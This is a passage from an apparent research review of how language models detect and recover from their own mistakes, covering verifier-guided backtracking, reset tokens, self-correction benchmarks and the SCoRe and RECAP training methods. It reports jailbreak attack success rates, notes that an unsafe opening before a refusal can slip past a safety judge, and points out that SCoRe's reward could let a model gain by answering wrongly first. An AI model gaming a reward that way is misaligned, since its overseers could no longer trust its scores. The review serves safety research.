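Going back one token helped very little, as expected from Section 2's argument about fresh draws when an error is systematic. Going back further gives the model a different text to continue. With the trained verifier controlling up to four deletions of six tokens each, accuracy on these difficult openings reached 92.1%. On 10,000 new openings with many square brackets, up to four deletions of four tokens reduced errors from 240 to 179 under the usual sampling settings.

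The second experiment used CodeLlama, a seven-billion-parameter model for programming, to write test cases for a simple Python function. Deletion guided by the verifier raised the share of requested cases that were both correct and distinct from 66.0% to 71.4%. With random verifier scores, the share was 66.3%, so deleting without detecting errors barely helped. The program also did better when it deleted only text that the verifier scored as very likely wrong, because this saved the few permitted deletions for serious errors.

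### Imperfect checkers and the right proportions

Checking token by token can also distort what the model writes. Suppose a two-bit string is valid if it contains at least one 0, and the model picks bits at random. The valid strings 00, 01 and 10 should each appear a third of the time. But the verifier accepts either first bit, and after a 1 it accepts only a 0, so the program writes 10 half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. Botta and colleagues prove that the same kind of distortion occurs with longer strings.

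Occasionally deleting acceptable text corrects the distortion. Sinclair and Jerrum described a suitable random walk in 1989. In the two-bit case, the program repeatedly picks one of its available moves with equal probability, where the moves are deleting the last token and adding any token the verifier accepts. From "0" it can delete the 0 or move to "00" or "01", and from "1" it can delete the 1 or move to "10". Over a long run it spends equal time at each of the three finished strings.

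For longer texts, equal chances would be far too slow, so the walk weights each step by an estimate of how many valid endings lie beyond it. Bad estimates for unfinished texts slow the walk down, but they don't change the proportions of finished strings as long as the weights on those strings are right. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) adopts the walk because it tolerates the mistakes that a trained verifier always makes. The paper also criticizes earlier backtracking methods for relying on ad hoc settings for when and how often to go back. Developers who need the right proportions have to accept deletions that would count as false undos elsewhere, though those who need only one good answer can ignore the proportions.

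### Once-More

*Once-More* (Gao, Ng and Wang, 2026) applies an external check to a model's reasoning, normally one sentence at a time. A program computes how uncertain the model was while writing the sentence and keeps the sentence if the uncertainty is below a threshold. Otherwise, a second language model, the verifier, either accepts the sentence or explains what is wrong with it. After a rejection, the program removes the sentence, adds the explanation to the context, lowers the probability of the tokens the model chose before, and lets the model try again. If that fails too, the program goes back to an earlier sentence.

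The explanation and the changed probabilities make an exact repeat less likely than after plain deletion. In one test, the program suppressed a token only at its original position. The model sometimes wrote a few new words, such as "Got it!", and then repeated the rejected sentence word for word. Accuracy was lower than without correction.

The measure of uncertainty is a form of perplexity based on the K most probable tokens at each position, where q(v_i) is the probability of the i-th:

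$$\text{PPL}^{(K)} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log q(v_i)\right)$$

Gao and colleagues say this value is close to 1 when one token dominates and rises as the probability spreads out, which is true for K = 1 but nearly reversed for their default, K = 5. With K = 5, five tokens with a probability of 0.2 each give 5, the lowest possible value, while one token at 0.96 and four at 0.01 give about 40. If the formula is applied as written, many of the model's most confident sentences would go to the verifier. The code may compute something else, since the paper's plots show higher values for wrong answers than for right ones. In their tests of different settings, K = 1 did at least as well as K = 5 in five of six comparisons.

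The main tests used Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode off, and the same model served as both writer and verifier. The 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 26.7% to 36.7%, which is three more of the 30 problems. Its accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 48.0% to 55.6%.

The explanation helped more than the changed probabilities. On GPQA, explanations alone raised the score by 3.5 points, changed probabilities alone by 0.4, and both together by 7.6. A better verifier also helped. A four-billion-parameter writer scored 16.7% on the AIME with a verifier of its own size and 33.3% with the 14-billion-parameter one. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the uncertainty check can miss confident errors.

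### Comparison with learned undo

The table sets these methods beside the undo actions from earlier sections.

| Method | What the user sees during streaming | What stays in the context | Extra computing | What detects the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backspace | the error, unless the program delays the text | nothing of the error | one more step for each deleted token, plus the rewriting | the model |
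| Reset token | nothing until the answer is complete, if the error is to stay hidden | the whole abandoned answer | a second answer | the model |
| Backtrack by count | text that runs a short buffer behind | the deleted passage | a few tokens, plus the rewriting | the model |
| Refusal partway (Qi and colleagues, Xu and colleagues) | the unsafe opening, then the refusal | both | only the opening | the model |
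| Token check (Botta and colleagues) | text that runs B tokens behind | nothing of the error | a tiny classifier at every token, plus the rewriting | a classifier that uses the model's internal state |
| Once-More | text that runs some sentences behind | an explanation of the error | a verifier call for about a quarter of sentences, plus the rewriting | an uncertainty threshold, then a second model |

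Refusing partway through an answer is the only one of these methods that needs nothing from the surrounding software, so it still works when someone downloads the model and runs it themselves. However, the user sees the unsafe opening. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the model starts refusing after "Absolutely, I can help you with that", which reveals nothing harmful, but an opening of 40 tokens can contain a usable instruction. A judge that rates such an answer safe because it ends in a refusal will miss that instruction.

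A provider could hold the text back and cut out the unsafe part, but an ordinary refusal doesn't mark where that part begins or signal that a program should remove anything. The reset token mainly adds that signal to Qi and colleagues' training. It doesn't clear the model's context, so Sinha and colleagues' finding about errors left there applies to resets as much as to visible refusals. Backspace and the token check don't leave the errors in context.

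*SAFER* (2025) moves the correction into the reasoning that precedes the answer. It trains a model to reason about whether a request is safe, and some of the training examples start with a wrong judgment and then correct it. If the provider hides the reasoning, the user never sees the mistake, and no part of the answer has to be removed.

The computation required depends mostly on the checker. The linear layer in Botta and colleagues' experiments adds almost none to a pass through the model, while a second language model adds a lot. Once-More took 2,448 seconds on the AIME test when it checked an eighth of the sentences and 6,103 seconds when it checked half, with the same accuracy. On competition mathematics, it used 17 to 21% fewer tokens than Self-Refine, which revises finished drafts.

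None of these four papers tests its method against a model with a learned undo action, but an indirect comparison is possible. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* gives four attack success rates for an ordinary model under GCG and altered sampling settings. All four match Qi and colleagues' results for Llama-2-7B-Chat to the decimal, and were probably taken from them. GCG succeeded 4 to 5% of the time against the model trained with RLBF and 18 to 19% against the one trained on recovery examples. With altered sampling settings, the rates were 3.7% and 11.3% on HEx-PHI, and both were 1% on MaliciousInstruct. The gap could have little to do with deletion, because the recovery examples came from only 256 harmful requests and involved no reinforcement learning, and the two methods may have started from different models.

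Gao and colleagues compare Once-More with S3c-MATH, which trains a model to correct its own steps in visible text. They took S3c-MATH's scores from its original paper. On grade-school problems with Llama 3 8B, S3c-MATH scored 82.9% and Once-More scored 79.0%. Once-More led the other three comparisons by 0.2 to 1.6 points. On simple arithmetic, where both methods had little room to improve, Once-More's external checker thus did about as well as training.

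The model and an external checker aren't always clearly separate, because the best signal of whether an answer is harmful may be inside the model but need an outside program to extract it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the special tokens that normally open an assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and examines the model's internal state there. That state distinguishes harmful answers from harmless ones far more clearly than the state at the last token the model wrote, and the difference grows as the answer gets longer. A model trained to reset or refuse has to act on what it computes at its own tokens, where this signal is weaker.

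## Whether recovery extends to mistakes outside the training examples

To recover from a mistake, a model has to detect it, go back, and do better on the second try. A final score combines all three steps, so it doesn't show where recovery failed. For example, a model that detects 60% of its mistakes, goes back in 80% of those cases and succeeds on 70% of its retries will repair about 34% of its mistakes.

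In the earlier results, recovery failed at different steps. *Reviser*'s models rarely detected plausible substitutes, while Llama usually reset under the AutoDAN attack but then often wrote a second unsafe answer. The models in this section's studies have no undo action, so they recover by writing a correction or changing their answer. These studies are useful because several isolate one of the three steps and some use the models' own mistakes.

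### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested how 14 open models without reasoning training handled the same errors in two places. Each error appeared once in the user's message, which the model had to reply to, and once in the model's own answer, through prefilling, where the model could continue or stop. Some errors were wrong answers to trivial questions, some were slips that GPT-4.1 had inserted into grade-school math solutions, and the rest were real errors that language models had made on harder problems. All of them count as planted because the tested model had not made them.

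Tsui measures a "blind spot", where A is the share of final answers that are correct:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{A_{\text{error in the model's answer}}}{A_{\text{error in the user's message}}}$$

The average was 64.5%. The models could detect and repair many of these errors, but they usually didn't go back when an error was in their own answer. Besides who appears to have made the error, the two versions differ in whether the model has to keep writing, since it must reply to a user's message but can stop after its own finished answer. In Tsui's printed example, a model whose prefilled answer gives 1 + 1 as 3 ends its turn there. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't show which difference explains the result. The distinction hardly matters for an undo action, because the model always has to delete during its own turn.

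Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without training. But every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the test can't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

The effect is much smaller for the models' own mistakes. When Tsui presented models' own uncorrected errors in the user's message, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the mistakes a model could have caught, because the models may have failed either to detect or to repair the rest. The main difficulty with planted errors was going back to correct them, but the models mostly failed to correct their own errors even when the chat format made them respond.

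### Supplying the doubt from outside

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (Theron, 2026) directly tested whether models detect their own mistakes. Four models with 7 to 15 billion parameters, none of them trained for reasoning, solved math problems step by step. After each step, they gave percentages for their confidence in that step and in the whole solution so far. Claude Opus 5.5 located the first wrong step without seeing these percentages. In a check against human labels, it found the exact step in 85 of 100 flawed solutions.

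Across 2,017 solutions with an error, the four models' average confidence in the solution at the first wrong step ranged from 95.1% to 99.9%. In Llama-3.1-8B, confidence fell by ten points or more at 8.7% of the wrong steps, compared with 4.1% of correct steps at the same depth. In the other three models, drops that large occurred at fewer than 2% of wrong steps. When a wrong step was compared with a correct step at the same depth, the wrong step had lower confidence 50% to 56% of the time, counting ties as half, where chance is 50%.

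Theron then supplied the missing doubt by setting the model's confidence directly. The program cut a solution off after its first wrong step, set both percentages to either 95% or 10%, and sampled eight continuations. It did the same after correct steps. In half of the runs, the prompt also told the model to recheck its work whenever its confidence was below 50%. The table gives the percentage of final answers that were correct in those runs, except in the "fresh attempt" column, which is instead calculated from the paper's counts of correct and incorrect solutions to the same pool of problems.

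| Model | Fresh attempt | After an error, 95% tag | After an error, 10% tag | After a correct step, 95% tag | After a correct step, 10% tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61 | 23.0 | 38.0 | 89.8 | 84.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55 | 16.6 | 32.5 | 76.2 | 53.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 42 | 6.9 | 9.4 | 69.3 | 58.3 |
| Phi-4 (14.7B) | 60 | 3.5 | 38.5 | 90.3 | 81.2 |

Three of the four models benefited from a warning that they almost never produced themselves. The same warning did harm when it followed a correct step, and Tsui's test of "Wait" could not measure that harm. For a monitor that triggered these warnings to do more good than harm, at least 59% of its alarms would have to be correct with Llama and at least 28% with Qwen.

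The fresh attempts did better than all the continuations from an error, including those with a warning. This supports deleting errors rather than correcting them in writing, because a deleted error can't influence the retry. The comparison is rough, though, because the pool contains problems that a model solved in 15% to 85% of its attempts, and the errors may come more often from the harder ones. A fresh attempt also starts from the beginning, while an undo action might keep the correct steps.

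Theron didn't test whether the models would find the errors when rereading their solutions separately, or whether their token probabilities indicated errors that their stated percentages didn't. Ye and colleagues' probe suggests that the network's internal state may contain some information about errors.

### Planted thoughts in reasoning models

Reasoning training seems to help a lot in Tsui's benchmark, where reasoning models had a small or even negative blind spot. This agrees with Sinha and colleagues' finding that a history of wrong sums did not harm the Qwen3 reasoning models. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) obtained much worse results in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*

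The researchers tested R1-Distill models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, which learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and two other model families, s1.1 and EXAONE Deep. They gave each model math, science and coding questions, inserted a passage at the start of its reasoning, and let the model continue from there. The passage was empty rambling, a solution to an unrelated question, a solution to a slightly altered question, or a wrong solution to the right question.

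When the researchers asked the models to judge such passages, the larger ones recognized nearly all of the unrelated solutions. But when the same passages appeared in their own reasoning, the models often kept working on the wrong question. In the worst case, accuracy fell 92% relative to its normal level. So the failure with unrelated passages comes after detection, or at least after the kind of detection that a direct question prompts. The models were poor at recognizing wrong solutions to the right question, even when asked.

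The researchers read 30 failures of the 70B model on short unrelated passages. In 28 of them, the model continued in the style of the planted passage. In 29, it stopped at least once to recheck itself, but only within the line of reasoning it was already following. Because a model can write "wait" without finding its mistake, counts of such phrases are weak evidence of recovery.

Adding "But wait, let me think again" to the planted passage raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points for wrong solutions and full-length solutions to altered questions, but the models still reached at most about half their normal accuracy. In Tsui's tests, adding "Wait" had closed most of the gap. One likely reason is that many of Tsui's errors are single slips, while these passages are long arguments that reach a wrong conclusion. No experiment isolates the effect of this difference.

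Larger models also did worse when the planted passage was only the first tenth of an unrelated solution. The smallest R1-Distill model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest, and the same general pattern appeared in the other two families.

### Recovery while the disturbance continues

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) found more recovery in a larger model. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to a model's internal state at every token, which pushes the text toward some topic. For example, the researchers asked the model to explain how to calculate probabilities while steering it toward body positions. The model writes the off-topic text itself, but the researchers cause it, so these errors fall between planted mistakes and the model's own.

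The steering was set so that first attempts averaged about 30 points out of 100 for relevance. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored the answers and marked a new attempt wherever the model explicitly started again. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of its answers and improved in 3.8%. Four smaller models, from 2 to 27 billion parameters, each improved in less than 1% of their answers. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 answers, so the restarts were not merely a habit of the model.

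To separate restarting from retrying, the researchers also took off-topic openings from steered answers and prefilled them into the same model with steering off. The model restarted 7.0% to 13.5% of the time, and about 95% of those restarts succeeded. In comparable runs with steering on, it restarted 2% to 3% of the time, and about half of those restarts succeeded. Reading the off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, so the model doesn't need a separate mechanism to detect the steering.

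Even without steering, the model left most of these openings uncorrected. That fits the results of Yang, Lee and colleagues, whose 70B model is a reasoning version of Llama-3.3-70B. The two studies disagree about the effect of model size, but they measure different things. One counts explicit restarts in five models, only one of them large, while the other measures final accuracy in three model families. Neither gives much reason to expect scale alone to make recovery reliable.

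McKenzie and colleagues also argue that the model resists steering after it restarts. Its text after a restart scored 54.5 for relevance. When they gave the steered model an equally long on-topic passage to continue, its continuation scored 30.4, and with no passage it scored 8.7. They conclude that on-topic context explains only about half of the improvement. Selection may explain part of the rest, because the 54.5 comes only from cases they had already classed as recoveries, which they defined as cases where the later attempt improved, while the fresh continuations include failures.

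### Teaching the habit of going back

An instruction to stop and return to the topic raised the 70B model's restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7%, but about half of the restarts succeeded with or without it. McKenzie and colleagues found a similar effect when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on responses with an off-topic start, an admission of the error and then a proper answer, leaving the off-topic part out of the loss. Training on more of this data produced more restarts, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed flat.

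Tsui got a better result by fine-tuning the same 8B model on 5,306 examples of reasoning that contain corrections. More than 98% of the examples had nothing to do with math, but the model's accuracy after planted errors in grade-school math rose from under 3% to 36%. This is one of the clearest cases of recovery carrying over to a new subject. However, the test errors were still planted. The training could also have improved the model's reasoning in other ways, though a control run suggests that the corrections account for a large share of the gain.

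The difference in success rates may come from the tests. In the steering experiment, the disturbance continues during the retry, so a model can go back at the right moment and be pushed off topic again. Nothing interferes with the second attempt on Tsui's problems, so going back helps if the model already knows how to solve the problem.

Tsui also suggests that ordinary models lack the habit because their training data rarely contains words such as "wait" or "hold on". The typical answer in OpenAssistant, the dataset from which Zhang and colleagues took their ordinary answers, has none, while the median in OpenThoughts3, a collection of examples generated by a reasoning model, is 170 per example.

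### Learning from another model's mistakes

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) compared supervised training with reinforcement learning on two Gemini models. The model answers a problem, is told that there might be an error, and answers again. It receives the same instruction whether or not its first answer was right. The test therefore tells the model when to go back, but the model has to decide whether to change its answer and, if so, find a better one.

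For the supervised version, the researchers paired wrong answers from the original model with right ones. As training on math problems went on, the model got better at correcting stored answers from the original model and worse at correcting its own new ones. The coding results, in percent, show a similar split. The second column gives results for repairing wrong programs written by an older model, PaLM 2. SCoRe is the researchers' own reinforcement learning method.

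| Training | PaLM 2's programs repaired | Own first attempt correct | Own second attempt correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| Supervised | 59.8 | 56.1 | 54.3 |
| SCoRe | 60.6 | 52.4 | 64.6 |

The supervised model did almost as well as SCoRe at fixing another model's mistakes, but it made its own answers worse when it revised them. The two tests also differ in that every program in the repair task is wrong, so the model never has to leave one alone, and the repair problems come from the same collection as the training problems. But changing right programs into wrong ones doesn't explain the whole result, because the supervised model also fixed fewer wrong programs. It turned a wrong program into a right one on 4.3% of the problems, compared with 7.9% for the original model.

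Reinforcement learning doesn't fix this automatically. A model can earn full reward by getting the first answer right and never changing it, and in the researchers' trials ordinary reinforcement learning led to that behavior. SCoRe avoids it in two stages. It first rewards only the second answer while holding the first close to the original model's. Then it rewards both, with a bonus for improvement. If r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the total reward, apart from a penalty for drifting from the original model, is

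$$r_1 + r_2 + \alpha(r_2 - r_1)$$

Two right answers receive a reward of 2, and a wrong answer followed by a right one receives 1 + α. Kumar and colleagues recommend an α above 1, so the formula as written rewards a corrected mistake more than two right answers. A model could increase its reward by getting the first answer wrong and then correcting it. The math results show no sign of this, since first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% with and without the bonus.

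On math, the original model's accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4% between attempts, while SCoRe's rose from 60.0% to 64.4%. SCoRe's change was 15.6 points better, but 14.4 of those points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of problems corrected between attempts rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%, so on math the model mainly learned when not to change its answer. On code, it also learned to fix mistakes, and the share of problems corrected rose from 7.9% to 15.2%.

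### Starting from flawed reasoning

Supervised training on other models' mistakes transferred poorly in that study, but planted mistakes can work better in reinforcement learning. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a method called RECAP to train R1-Distill models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. For some harmful requests, RECAP starts the model's reasoning with up to 500 words from a less safe model. For some harmless requests, it uses reasoning from a model that refuses too readily. The reward depends only on the final answer, and the model is trained only on the tokens it wrote itself, so it has to find its own way to recover from the planted mistake.

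The next table compares RECAP with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same requests, for the 8B model. Figures are the percentage of safe answers, except in the last row, which is a helpfulness score on harmless requests that look risky.

| Test | Ordinary RL | RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, flawed opening planted | 79.2 | 98.7 |
| Harmful requests, nothing planted | 96.8 | 99.7 |
| WildJailbreak, a set of disguised requests | 72.9 | 88.8 |
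| GCG | 71.0 | 88.1 |
| ReNeLLM, requests inside innocent scenarios | 61.2 | 84.0 |
| CodeAttack, requests disguised as code (three versions) | 51.9–63.1 | 78.9–84.8 |
| Harmless requests (XSTest) | 78.0 | 91.9 |

Only the first row resembles the planted training examples. The gains in the other rows are good evidence that the training carries over to different inputs, though the attacks still succeeded 11% to 21% of the time. It's less clear whether the gains come from recovery, because a safe final answer doesn't show whether the model began reasoning unsafely and corrected itself or was safe from the start. Peng and colleagues report that RECAP models revise their reasoning more often than models with ordinary training, which suggests that some of the gain comes from recovery.

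Several comparisons rule out simpler explanations for the gains. The model did worse when trained with planted openings of safe reasoning than with no planted openings, probably because it could earn the reward by continuing the safe reasoning. Planting flawed reasoning for every harmful request was worse than planting it for only some, because the model then had no practice at starting safely on its own. The source of the flawed reasoning made little difference, as a Qwen model trained on openings from a small Llama model did about as well as one trained on openings from a Qwen-based model.

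An attacker could also insert the same flawed opening again after the model had recovered from it. After three rounds of this, 97.4% of the RECAP model's answers were safe, compared with 69.7% for a model given ordinary training.

All of these mistakes concern safety. The researchers found that models not trained with RECAP also do worse on math problems when given flawed reasoning, but they did not include such reasoning in RECAP's math training and left recovery in math to future work. They note that useful mistakes are harder to choose for math because many lines of reasoning can lead to a right or a wrong answer. Kumar and colleagues' math results suggest that finding a better answer would also be difficult.

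### Going back or starting several times

Even when a model recovers well, making many independent attempts may be a better use of the same computing. Qin and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, used equal amounts of computing to compare models that search and backtrack within one long output with models that make many independent attempts. Backtracking did better on Sudoku but worse on Countdown, the number puzzle from Section 4, where rolling back had also added little.

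Qin and Alvarez-Melis give two reasons why backtracking can lower performance. Training on fixed examples of search can lock a model into a poor strategy, and training it to write out every step can discourage reasoning it would otherwise do silently. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) examines such unwritten reasoning in models that work through several internal steps before answering a multiple-choice question, and tracks which answer leads at each step. In 32% of cases, one answer led for at least three steps before another overtook it and became the final choice. Accuracy was 34% higher in those cases, but this doesn't show that the reversals caused the improvement, and only 52% of them ended on the correct answer.

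Independent attempts and corrections can also work together. Kumar and colleagues let their SCoRe model generate 32 solutions per math problem and took the most common answer. Making all 32 attempts independently raised accuracy by 7.4%, while making 16 attempts and revising each one once raised it by 10.5%.
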